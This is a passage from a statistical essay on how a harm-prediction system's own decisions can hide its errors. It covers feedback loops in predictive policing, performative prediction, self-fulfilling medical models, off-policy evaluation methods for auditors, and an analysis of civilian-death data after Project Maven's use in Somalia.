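*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for algorithms that choose repeatedly among several options, and gives exact formulas for a small case. Translated into harm, the case is a system that tries actions A and B once each, then tries whichever did less harm once more, choosing A in a tie. If both have a true harm rate of 20%, the estimate for A averages 26.4% and the estimate for B 21.6%. An action with a lucky early result tends to be tried again, which pulls its estimate back towards the truth, while an action with an unlucky one tends not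 to be, so its estimate stays too high.

Overestimating the harm of an action can lead to more harm, because a planner who avoids one action usually takes another. If the avoided action harms people 5% of the time and its replacement 10%, the false alarm doubles the harm. Denrell and March found that learning more slowly gives some protection, but it also means staying longer with options that really are bad. In a harm model, staying with those options hurts people, which is why deliberate exploration needs the safeguards that a later section discusses.

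### When the estimate is too low

When the system underestimates an action's harm, it keeps taking the action and so keeps collecting outcomes. Suppose a model predicts harm in 1% of actions in the open. Developers would expect 5 recorded harms in 500 such actions. If they find 20, retraining on those outcomes raises the estimate.

It raises the estimate only as far as the recorded data support. With enough data, the estimate for buildings will settle at the recorded 4%, whatever its starting value.

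| | Harm is visible | Harm is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate too high | The system avoids the action. Few outcomes arrive, and the estimate stays too high. | The system avoids the action. Any outcomes that do arrive can push the estimate down past the truth. |
| Estimate too low | The system keeps acting. Recorded harm exceeds the forecast, and retraining raises the estimate. | The system keeps acting. Recorded harm matches the low forecast, and people keep getting hurt. |

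An experiment with small language models suggests how much depends on seeing failures. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had models do simulated shopping tasks by day and retrained them each night on the attempts a judge accepted. When acceptance was based on the true outcome, the average score on a fixed exam rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. One such model stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of a simulated year. Other models judged their own attempts after hearing the user's reaction. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

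Kongsilp also tried a separate program that judged attempts from the user's reaction. One version mistook polite thanks for approval, and three of the five models that used it collapsed after the first night, when each learned from one to three failed attempts. In a customer-service test, a better version read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Better reading of the reactions could not have fixed this, because the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked.

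The year-long run with true outcomes suggests that retraining on its own actions does not by itself ruin a model. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, final scores were generally lower when failures made up a larger share of the accepted attempts (rank correlation −0.81). But keeping failures out was not enough. Four models that learned from a stricter judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60 because they had too few examples to learn from. The experiment was narrow, since the shopping users were simulated and the models mostly gained or lost the habit of completing a purchase.

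### When the prediction decides where people look

So far, the chance of detecting harm has been fixed in each setting. In the air wars, it also depended on the forecast, because people were less likely to look for civilians afterwards if none had been forecast. This dependence can make almost any estimate appear correct.

Suppose investigators divide their effort in proportion to predicted harm, so that halving the prediction halves the chance of detection. In the buildings category, 20% of actions hurt people, but the model predicts 4%. Investigators detect 20% of the harm there, so the recorded rate is 20% × 20% = 4%, which matches the prediction. If the estimate then falls to 2% by chance, investigators detect only 10% of the harm. The recorded rate becomes 20% × 10% = 2%, and the new estimate looks just as accurate as the old one. If detection falls faster than the prediction does, each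 round of retraining lowers the estimate further, and it can shrink to zero while 20% of the actions still hurt people.

Researchers have studied this kind of loop most fully in predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial program, against drug crime in Oakland, California. They used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. When they fed the crimes that simulated patrols discovered back into PredPol, its forecasts moved far from the true rates and kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods. Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), warns that such software may amplify biases already present in criminal justice. Some readers asked whether the finding still held, since PredPol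 learns from crime reports and not from arrests. HRDAG replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the loop to an urn of red and black balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to A if it was red or to B if it was black.
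2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate of that area.
3. After a discovery, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is the system's estimate of A's share of the crime. If both areas have the same crime rate, the correct share is one half, but the urn's share settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

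If the crime rates differ, the urn exaggerates the difference. Suppose crime turns up on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should receive 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it receives all of them. This happens because the chance of adding a black ball is the chance of visiting B multiplied by the chance of finding crime there, so the system counts its own past visits as evidence about crime. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols based on estimated drug use, but the urn gave it 100%.

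The urn can take a very long time to approach its limit. If the urn with rates of 10% and 11% starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share reaches only about 61% after about 240,000 visits. When crime rates are nearly equal, the limit is therefore more extreme than what would happen to a real police force within a few years, although a large initial imbalance can do damage from the start.

Reports from residents help a great deal, at least if residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula Ensign and colleagues derive puts the busier Oakland area at about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. In practice, reporting rates are less even. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews a simulation based on Bogotá that predicted too few hot spots in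 districts where victims seldom reported crimes. Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding more of the discoveries from places that police visit often, a form of the reweighting that the next section explains.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore to compare PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to places with many recent crimes. They found feedback loops in both. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. In some of the settings, police drifted towards White neighbourhoods, so the direction of bias found in Oakland doesn't hold for every city. A randomized field trial in their review found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. The trial did not measure the long-term effects of feedback, so the evidence for runaway loops still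 comes mainly from simulations and proofs.

A patrol planner sends more patrols where crime has been discovered, so records accumulate from one area. A harm model instead leads the system to act less where harm has been recorded and more where it hasn't. If people also check less where they expect less harm, the system will act most often in the places people check least.

### Stable models and accurate models

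In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They distinguish two goals for a model whose use changes the data. Here, θ denotes the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that its use produces.

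- A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model predicts D(θ*) better. Retraining then returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if its average error on its own data D(θ) is the lowest that any model achieves on the data it produces itself.

One of their examples, a biased coin, shows that the stable and optimal models can differ. Suppose the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and its prediction changes the coin's probability of landing heads to 0.7 + 0.2θ. At θ = 0.25 the model is stable, because it predicts heads 75% of the time and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. At θ = 0.33 it predicts 83% and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but the average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. This second model is optimal because, although it overestimates how often the coin lands heads, it makes the coin easier to predict. Neither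 stability nor optimality measures whether the outcomes are good for anyone.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. Under similar conditions, stable models are close to optimal ones. Otherwise, they can be far apart, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

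All this assumes that the developers see every outcome. If they don't, a stable model may be inaccurate even about the situation it has created. The model that predicts 4% everywhere is stable, since retraining gives 4% again after 500 building actions or 800, but its estimate for buildings is a fifth of the true rate. If a model's estimates stop changing, an auditor should not take this as a sign that they are right.

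Even full records aren't enough if the system's own decisions alter what developers want to measure. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender system whose decisions changed the probability of a positive outcome by 20%. The model began without bias. After about 10,000 steps of retraining, its error had settled at roughly 0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other, because it had learned the outcomes it helped produce rather than the users' underlying interests.

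The most encouraging result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that the average outcome has two parts: a stable signal s, which the model does not influence, and β times the current prediction. Plain retraining then follows the rule

next estimate = s + β × current estimate.

Three successive estimates are enough to calculate both parts. If they are 10%, 14% and 16%, the second change is half the first, so β is 0.5 and s is 14% − 0.5 × 10% = 9%. With continued retraining, the estimate would converge to 18%, half of which is the model's own influence. If β is 1 or more, plain retraining does not converge, but Hardt shows that a large enough penalty on big predictions makes it converge to a scaled-down version of s.

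Hardt's method could help an auditor who has the old versions of a model, as long as conditions did not change between versions and there are enough data to limit the effect of chance on the estimates. It also requires every kind of situation to keep occurring, which fails once a system has abandoned an action. Hidden harm is a different problem, because retraining can find only the stable part of the record. For buildings, that is still only 4%. In the example where investigators look in proportion to predicted harm, s is zero and β is 1, so the record has no stable signal.

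### Medical predictions that confirm themselves

A harmful prediction can also come true when everyone can see the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who benefit least.

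Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
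| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the model's use has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

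Calibration does reveal a change in this case, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. Retraining would remove that clue. The new model would predict 20%, which matches the recorded outcomes, and doctors would have a stronger reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it did not change treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. Perfect calibration both before and after deployment is therefore a bad sign in a model meant to improve decisions.

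The reverse can happen too. If a warning leads doctors to give a treatment that works, the patients at highest risk do well, and the model appears to have raised false alarms. The same could happen with buildings. Suppose planners respond to a predicted harm rate of 20% by waiting until people have left, which cuts the rate to 5%. If nobody records the wait as part of the action, the retrained model will predict 5%, planners will see no need to wait, and the rate will return to 20%.

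So a rise in the AUC can be a good or bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse simple cases with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In these cases, an auditor can tell which it is if they also know the old treatment policy and whether the predicted outcome is desirable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend tracking changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, and ideally running a randomized trial of the model's use.

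### Signs an auditor can test for

No single symptom proves that a system is hiding its errors, but several are cheap to look for.

| Symptom | Test | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded harm rate stays flat while the mix of actions changes | Compare periods with different shares of each kind of action | The kinds of action are equally risky |
| Outsiders find most of the harm | Note who first reported each case, separately for each setting | Outsiders use a broader definition of harm |
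| Recorded harm rises and falls with the number of checks | Compare harms per action with checks per action | People check more after dangerous actions |
| People rarely check low-risk predictions | Compare the share checked at each level of predicted risk | Checks are scarce and the predictions are good |
| High estimates rest on a few old outcomes | List abandoned actions with the number and date of their outcomes | The actions really are dangerous |
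| Accuracy improves but injuries do not fall | Track outcomes alongside accuracy | The situations have become more dangerous |

The auditor needs a lot of data to draw conclusions from the flat rate. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out the possibility that detection is 32% in both settings and buildings are four times as risky. In that case, the move from 500 to 800 building actions per thousand should have raised the recorded rate from 4% to 5.4%. With a thousand actions in each period, this difference is only about one and a half standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 in each period, it is more than three. The auditor also needs evidence from outside the record that buildings are riskier, such as engineering studies or experience elsewhere.

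A model's average accuracy can make it look worse or better than it is. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers hospitals where a high predicted risk prompts preventive treatment. Monitoring that ignores this treatment can raise too many false alarms, while doctors who trust the model too much can delay the discovery that it has got worse. The paper proposes monitoring performance separately for patients with similar characteristics and adding up small discrepancies over time until the total passes a limit. This works only under certain assumptions, such as that any bias in who gets treated stays constant. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) similarly argues that average performance is not necessarily the best thing to monitor, and that an auditor first has to define which effect of the model matters.

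Good results on the cases developers can see may also not carry over to the rest. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) identify the worst case as one in which the sample behaves as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. Something like this would happen if a unit took extra care at sites it knew inspectors would visit.

Outside reports, which revealed so much of the harm in the Joint Staff's 2018 review, are valuable here even when they are incomplete, and changes in them over time can be especially informative. Suppose a monitoring group learns of 30% of harmful actions, both in the open and in buildings. Its count would rise from about 38 in the first thousand actions to 51 in the second, while the system's own count stayed at 40. The group can miss most of the harm and the comparison will still work, as long as the share it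 finds stays about the same in both settings and both periods.

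## Estimating the harm of a new policy from old decisions

Developers who find that a system's choices have hidden its errors will want to change the rule it follows. Trying out a new rule may hurt people, so they first need to know how much harm it would cause. Off-policy evaluation estimates that harm from decisions made under an older rule. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that uses its logs to estimate what a new way of choosing advertisements would earn, without experimenting on real users.

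The older rule is the logging policy, and μ(a | x) is its propensity, the probability that it takes action a in situation x. The new rule is the target policy, which takes the action with probability π(a | x). If h(x, a) is the average true harm of action a in situation x, the developers want to know

V(π) = the average over situations of Σₐ π(a | x) × h(x, a).

Assume for now that someone records every outcome correctly, so R = Y. The problem is still hard because each line of the log contains the outcome of only one action.

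### Twenty-five tries

Suppose a system made 500 decisions and chose option B in 25 of them (5%). B's true harm rate is 10%, and the developers want to estimate the harm of a policy that always chooses B. If the system chose B at random, the 25 outcomes are a fair sample. Their average has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 25), or 6 percentage points. The developers will typically see two or three harmful outcomes, but they have a 7% chance of seeing none.

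Few systems choose actions by lottery. Suppose instead that half of the 500 situations are easy and half are hard, and that B causes harm in 4% of easy situations and 16% of hard ones. Always taking B would still cause harm 10% of the time. But the old policy took B in only 8% of the easy situations (20 times) and 2% of the hard ones (5 times). On average, the tries in each group produce 0.8 harmful outcomes, so the harm rate among all 25 tries is 1.6 / 25 = 6.4%. This is lower than the true 10% because the old policy took B mostly in easy situations, where B is safer.

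### Modelling the harm

The direct estimate starts with a harm model ĥ(x, a), fitted to the log. The analyst goes through the n logged situations, asks what the target policy would do in each, and averages the model's predictions for those actions:

V̂(direct) = (1/n) Σₖ Σₐ π(a | xₖ) × ĥ(xₖ, a).

The estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the truth as data accumulate, if the model becomes accurate for the actions the target policy would take. In this example, a model that distinguishes easy from hard situations would become accurate. One that treats them alike would predict 6.4% everywhere, 2.4 points too high in easy situations and 9.6 points too low in hard ones. The bias is the average of these errors over the target policy's choices, or −3.6 points.

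More data will not remove this kind of bias. Dudík and colleagues point out that developers usually fit the model without considering the target policy, so it may be inaccurate in the places that matter to that policy even if it is accurate elsewhere. A harm model is especially prone to this problem because a new policy is most interesting where it differs from what the system used to do.

### Reweighting the outcomes

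Inverse propensity weighting does without a harm model. It uses the recorded outcomes and gives each one a weight to make up for how often the old policy took that action:

V̂(weighted) = (1/n) Σₖ [π(aₖ | xₖ) / μ(aₖ | xₖ)] × Yₖ.

In any given situation, the old policy takes action a with probability μ(a | x), so the expected value of one term is

Σₐ μ(a | x) × [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × h(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) × h(x, a).

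The propensities cancel, leaving the target policy's harm, so the estimate is unbiased, or right on average, even in a small log. In the example, a try of B has a weight of 1/0.08 = 12.5 in an easy situation and 1/0.02 = 50 in a hard one. The expected estimate is (0.8 × 12.5 + 0.8 × 50) / 500 = 10%.

This method fails when the propensities are wrong. An analyst who knows only that the system took B 5% of the time would give every try a weight of 20 and get 6.4% again. The safest way to get propensities is what Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging", in which the system records the probability of each choice when it makes it. Reconstructing propensities later is harder, and it can fail completely if the choice depended on something that wasn't recorded. For example, if an operator picked B after seeing an empty street on a screen, and nobody recorded that, no weight based on x will correct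 for it.

Large weights also make the estimate unstable. A single harmful outcome in a hard situation adds 50/500, or 10 percentage points, and the standard error rises from about 6 points to 9. Analysts often cap the weights to reduce this variance, but this introduces some bias. Because harm is never negative, a cap can only lower the weighted estimate. In this example, capping the weights at 20 would lower the expected estimate to 5.2%.

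### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted outcomes to correct it:

V̂(doubly robust) = (1/n) Σₖ { Σₐ π(a | xₖ) × ĥ(xₖ, a) + [π(aₖ | xₖ) / μ̂(aₖ | xₖ)] × [Yₖ − ĥ(xₖ, aₖ)] }.

Here μ̂ is the analyst's estimate of the propensity. If the harm model is right, the differences Y − ĥ average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the model is wrong but the propensities are right, the weighted differences correct the model's error. The crude model that predicts 6.4% everywhere predicts 0.48 too many harmful outcomes across the 20 easy tries and 0.48 too few across the 5 hard ones. With correct weights, the correction is (−0.48 × 12.5 + 0.48 × 50) / 500 = 3.6%, which brings the estimate to 10%.

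| Expected estimate for "always B" (truth: 10%) | Correct propensities | 5% assumed everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, crude model | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Weighted | 10% | 6.4% |
| Doubly robust, crude model | 10% | 6.4% |
| Doubly robust, correct model | 10% | 10% |

In practice, the model and the propensities are both usually somewhat wrong. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the model's error multiplied by the propensity's relative error, averaged over the target policy's choices. If the model is off by 5 points on average and no propensity is off by more than 10%, the bias is at most half a point.

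They also tested the three methods on nine public classification datasets, where the correct answer for every case is known. They hid the results of all but one randomly chosen action per case, then compared each estimate with the truth 500 times. The direct estimate had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimate had smaller errors than plain weighting. The conditions were favourable because the propensities were known exactly and every action was equally likely.

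When harm is rare, the doubly robust estimate gains only a little precision. Even a perfect model would reduce the standard error in the easy-and-hard example only from 9.2 points to 8.5, because knowing that an action has a 16% risk of harm doesn't reveal which tries will hurt someone. The estimate is useful here mainly because it offers a second way to avoid bias.

Analysts lose that protection if they use the same outcomes twice. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) warns that the target policy must not depend on the outcomes used to evaluate it. The harm model must not depend on those outcomes either. Suppose the 500 decisions were split evenly among 20 options, each of which causes harm 10% of the time. There is a 77% chance that at least one option causes no harm in its 25 decisions. Developers who choose that option and estimate its harm from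 the same 25 decisions will get zero, although the true rate is 10%. They can avoid this error by choosing the policy on one part of the log and evaluating it on another.

### Options nobody has tried

All of this assumes support, which means that μ(a | x) is above zero wherever π(a | x) is. If the system never took a third option, C, then any harm rate for C from 0% to 100% would have produced the same log. The data therefore contain no information about C unless the analyst assumes that C resembles something the system did try.

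The formulas produce estimates without any warning of the problem. For a policy that always takes C, every term in the weighted estimate is zero, so the program returns a harm rate of 0%. The direct estimate is whatever the model extrapolates, and the doubly robust estimate is the same number with no correction. An auditor can catch this by checking the average weight, which is 0 here but should be close to 1.

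If the target policy would use C only some of the time, the log still narrows the range of possible harm. Suppose the policy would take C in 10% of situations, and its other choices contribute 4 percentage points of harm. The total must then lie between 4% and 14%.

Support fails routinely in systems that act whenever a predicted risk is below a fixed limit, because such a rule has propensities of only 0 and 1. If the limit is 5%, an evaluator can use the log to estimate the harm from actions allowed under a stricter limit of 3%, but not under a looser limit of 8%, because the system never took the actions with predicted risks between 5% and 8%. Randomizing the rule slightly would create support, but somebody would have to accept the risk of the extra actions.

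### How much the log is worth

A log can satisfy the support condition and still be nearly useless. A common measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted outcomes that would be as informative. When the system picked B by lottery, the 500 decisions had an effective sample size of 25. In the version with easy and hard situations, it falls to 16. Even this is generous, because 16 equal outcomes would give a standard error of 7.5 points and the true figure is 9.2. The formula uses only the weights, so it misses the fact that the heaviest outcomes here are also the riskiest.

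Better statistics can help only so much. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, prove a limit for cases in which exact situations practically never repeat and no reliable outcome model is available. Once n is large enough, the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is at least

(E[w²σ²] + E[w²M²]) / (700n),

where w is the weight π/μ, σ² is the highest variance an outcome can have in that situation, M is the highest average harm possible there, and E averages over the old policy's decisions. Their proof imagines that an independent coin toss decides whether an action is harmful in each situation, so nothing learned in one situation carries over to another.

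If the old policy took B with the same propensity p everywhere, E[w²] equals 1/p, and the limit is proportional to 1/(pn), where pn is the expected number of times the system tried B. A log ten times as long therefore doesn't lower the limit if the system was a tenth as likely to try B. But the constant of 700 makes the formula a poor guide to the actual error. With 10,000 decisions, a propensity of 5%, M = 1 and σ = 0.3, the limit is about 0.2 percentage points, while the weighted estimate for B has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

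Wang and colleagues show that weighting and doubly robust estimation both match the limit up to a constant factor. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) shows that weighting does worse when there are no situations to tell apart. In the extreme case where B always caused harm, the plain average of the outcomes would be exactly 100%, but the weighted estimate would have a standard error of 19 points, because the number of times B was tried varies by chance around 25 while the formula always divides by 500.

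Real situations rarely repeat exactly but often resemble each other, so they lie between the two extremes. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an estimator called SWITCH, which uses the model where weights are large and the recorded outcomes elsewhere. In their experiments, its errors were often much smaller than those of earlier methods. This design matters when auditing a harm model, because the largest weights belong to the actions the system was least likely to take, and for these SWITCH returns the model's own estimate.

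### Long sequences of decisions

Many systems take several actions before harm occurs or is avoided. A hospital adjusts a treatment every day, and an AI agent may run dozens of commands to finish a task. The weight for the whole sequence of actions, or trajectory, is the product of the weights at each step.

Suppose the target policy prescribes one specific action at each of ten steps, and the old policy took that action with probability one half each time. On average, only one trajectory in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches the target policy at every step, and it gets a weight of 1,024. In a log of 10,000 trajectories, about ten match. If 10% of matching trajectories end in harm, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about a million trajectories. With twenty steps, only about one trajectory in a million matches.

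*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. The horizon is the number of steps. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the mean squared error of a standard weighted estimate can grow in proportion to 2 to the power of the horizon. A popular variant gives steadier estimates but adds some bias, and it can still need exponentially many trajectories.

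Guo and colleagues showed that old decisions are easier to reuse when a system chooses among fixed procedures of several steps. If both policies use the same five-step procedures and differ only in how they choose between them, a ten-step trajectory contains only two choices, and one trajectory in four matches. If the new policy changes only one three-step procedure, used once per trajectory, the analyst can ignore the weights from all the other steps.

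*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* weights individual steps instead of whole trajectories, according to how often each of the two policies reaches that situation and takes that action. In the ten-step example, if both policies reach the same situations equally often, about 5,000 of the 10,000 trajectories provide a usable record at each step, compared with ten that match at every step.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares trajectory weighting with step-by-step methods for problems with a limited number of situations and actions. The squared error of trajectory weighting, including its doubly robust version, grows exponentially with the horizon. The error of the best step-by-step methods grows only with the square of the horizon, and with enough data they reach the lowest variance possible for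 an unbiased estimate. Doubling the horizon from ten to twenty steps would therefore multiply the error bound by 4 instead of about 1,000.

The saving depends on each step's record including everything from earlier steps that affects what happens next. If a first strike drives a family into a cellar and the record for the second step doesn't include this, a step-by-step estimate treats the second strike like any other on that building. Logging more data of the same kind doesn't remove the resulting bias. Trajectory weighting avoids this error, which is a reason to use it for short sequences.

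### When most of the harm is hidden

Now suppose that not every outcome is recorded. The system again picks B by lottery in 5% of decisions, and B causes harm 10% of the time, but only 20% of that harm is recorded. Even with perfect propensities, the weighted estimate converges on 10% × 20% = 2%.

As before, a longer log only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The doubly robust estimate doesn't help either, because a model fitted to the recorded outcomes also predicts 2%, so the method's two components agree. Only one component has to be right for the method to estimate recorded harm correctly, but neither estimates true harm.

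Comparisons between policies may reverse if a larger share of the harm is recorded for one action than for another. If option A causes harm 5% of the time and 80% of that harm is recorded, A's estimate converges on 4%. If option B causes harm 10% of the time but only 20% of it is recorded, B's estimate converges on 2%, so B looks half as dangerous as A when it is twice as dangerous.

A full correction has to undo both filters. Let q(x, a) be the observation probability for harmful outcomes, P(O = 1 | x, a, Y = 1). Then

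V̂(corrected) = (1/n) Σₖ [π(aₖ | xₖ) / (μ(aₖ | xₖ) × q(xₖ, aₖ))] × Rₖ

is unbiased, as long as nobody records harm that did not happen and both probabilities are right and above zero. For B, the product of the two is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so each recorded harm counts a hundred times.

The corrected estimate depends on very few records. In 500 decisions, the expected number of recorded harms from B is 0.5, and there is a 60% chance of none. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 14 percentage points, more than twice what it was when every outcome was visible. Restoring the earlier precision would take about 2,500 decisions. An error in q also directly biases the estimate, so an analyst who wrongly believes that 40% of harm is recorded will converge on 5%.

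Propensities can come from the system's own log, but the observation probability depends on investigators, relatives and cameras. Estimating it requires other methods, especially when the harm itself affects whether anyone sees it. Later sections describe these methods.

### Outcomes for one action only

A bank that refuses a loan has no repayment to observe. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback*, argue that the usual definition of a policy's value breaks down here, because it includes a result for refused applicants that does not exist. Their replacement is

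V₁(π) = E[Y(1) × π(X)],

where Y(1) is the outcome if the bank approves the loan, X is the applicant's file and π(X) is the chance that the target policy approves. A refusal counts as zero because the bank neither gains nor loses money. The same definition suits a harm model if holding off really does nothing. It would be wrong in a hospital, where an untreated patient can get worse and doctors can record it.

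Even with this definition, the three standard estimates fail if the decision-maker knew something that isn't in the file. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files and 200 of them would default. A loan officer who meets them in person approves 600 of the 800 who would repay and 50 of the 200 who would default. The default rate among borrowers is 50/650 = 7.7%. The officer approved 65% of applicants, so an analyst who divides the 50 defaults by 0.65 estimates 77 defaults per 1,000 applicants, again 7.7%. If the bank approved everyone, the rate would be 20%.

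The correct weight for a defaulter is 1/0.25, which turns the 50 observed defaults into 200. Chu and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of approval given both the file and the outcome. Nobody can calculate that probability from the approved loans alone, because the bank never learns which refused applicants would have defaulted. To address this, Chu and colleagues use a shadow variable, a recorded quantity that is related to repayment but does not itself affect approval.

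The same problem arises with air strikes. Officers approve or reject a proposed strike partly based on what they see in a live video feed. If the database contains only the target type and the damage estimate, the harm from approved strikes will understate the harm a more permissive policy would cause when striking targets with the same recorded details.

### Project Maven in Somalia

A dispute over one of the first military uses of AI targeting shows how far a real record can fall short of these requirements. US special forces in Somalia received Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of American strikes in the two years on either side of that date. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more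 accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts from that article, which imply the deaths per strike in the last row:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

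An off-policy estimate would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the public record lacks both the action and its propensity. Shabibi can only compare the periods before and after December 2017, which treats every later strike as a Maven strike. If half of those strikes used Maven and the risk for the others stayed at 14%, the risk for the Maven strikes would have to be 26% for the average to be 20%.

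Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in risk per strike is harder to establish. If about 9 of the first 64 strikes and 31 of the next 153 harmed civilians, the difference is 6 percentage points with a standard error of more than 5, so it could easily be due to chance.

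The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Bot Mutiny reports that the Intercept article names these changes, along with greater use of private contractors, as contributing factors too. If the looser rules doubled the risk per strike and Maven then cut it by 28%, the share of harmful strikes would rise from 14% to 20%. The same rise would occur if the rules had made no difference and Maven had increased the risk.

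The way people recorded harm may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on pre-2019 strikes, and 2019 is in the middle of the second period. If monitors went from discovering 50% of harmful strikes to discovering 72%, a constant true risk of 28% would look like a rise from 14% to 20%. The totals also depend on which strikes are counted. The same page lists 91 to 167 locally reported deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007, but the minimums for just the four years in the comparison add up to 104, probably because the two counts include different strikes.

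The official record would have been far worse training data. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained in early 2020 that its operations in Somalia over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in a strike in April 2018. A model trained on that account would have had only one example of a harmful strike.

Documented civilian deaths rose substantially after Maven arrived, and the public record contains no sign of the improvement its advocates describe. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians, but these figures neither support nor refute that claim.

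Even a complete list of Maven strikes would not by itself show how adopting Maven changed the total harm. The three estimators assume that the same situations arise under any policy, but one of Maven's purposes is to find more targets, faster. A harm rate per strike does not show the harm added by strikes that would not have happened without the software. To estimate the effect of adopting Maven, an analyst would need to compare harm per month, or per district, in places that received it at different times for reasons unrelated to the fighting.

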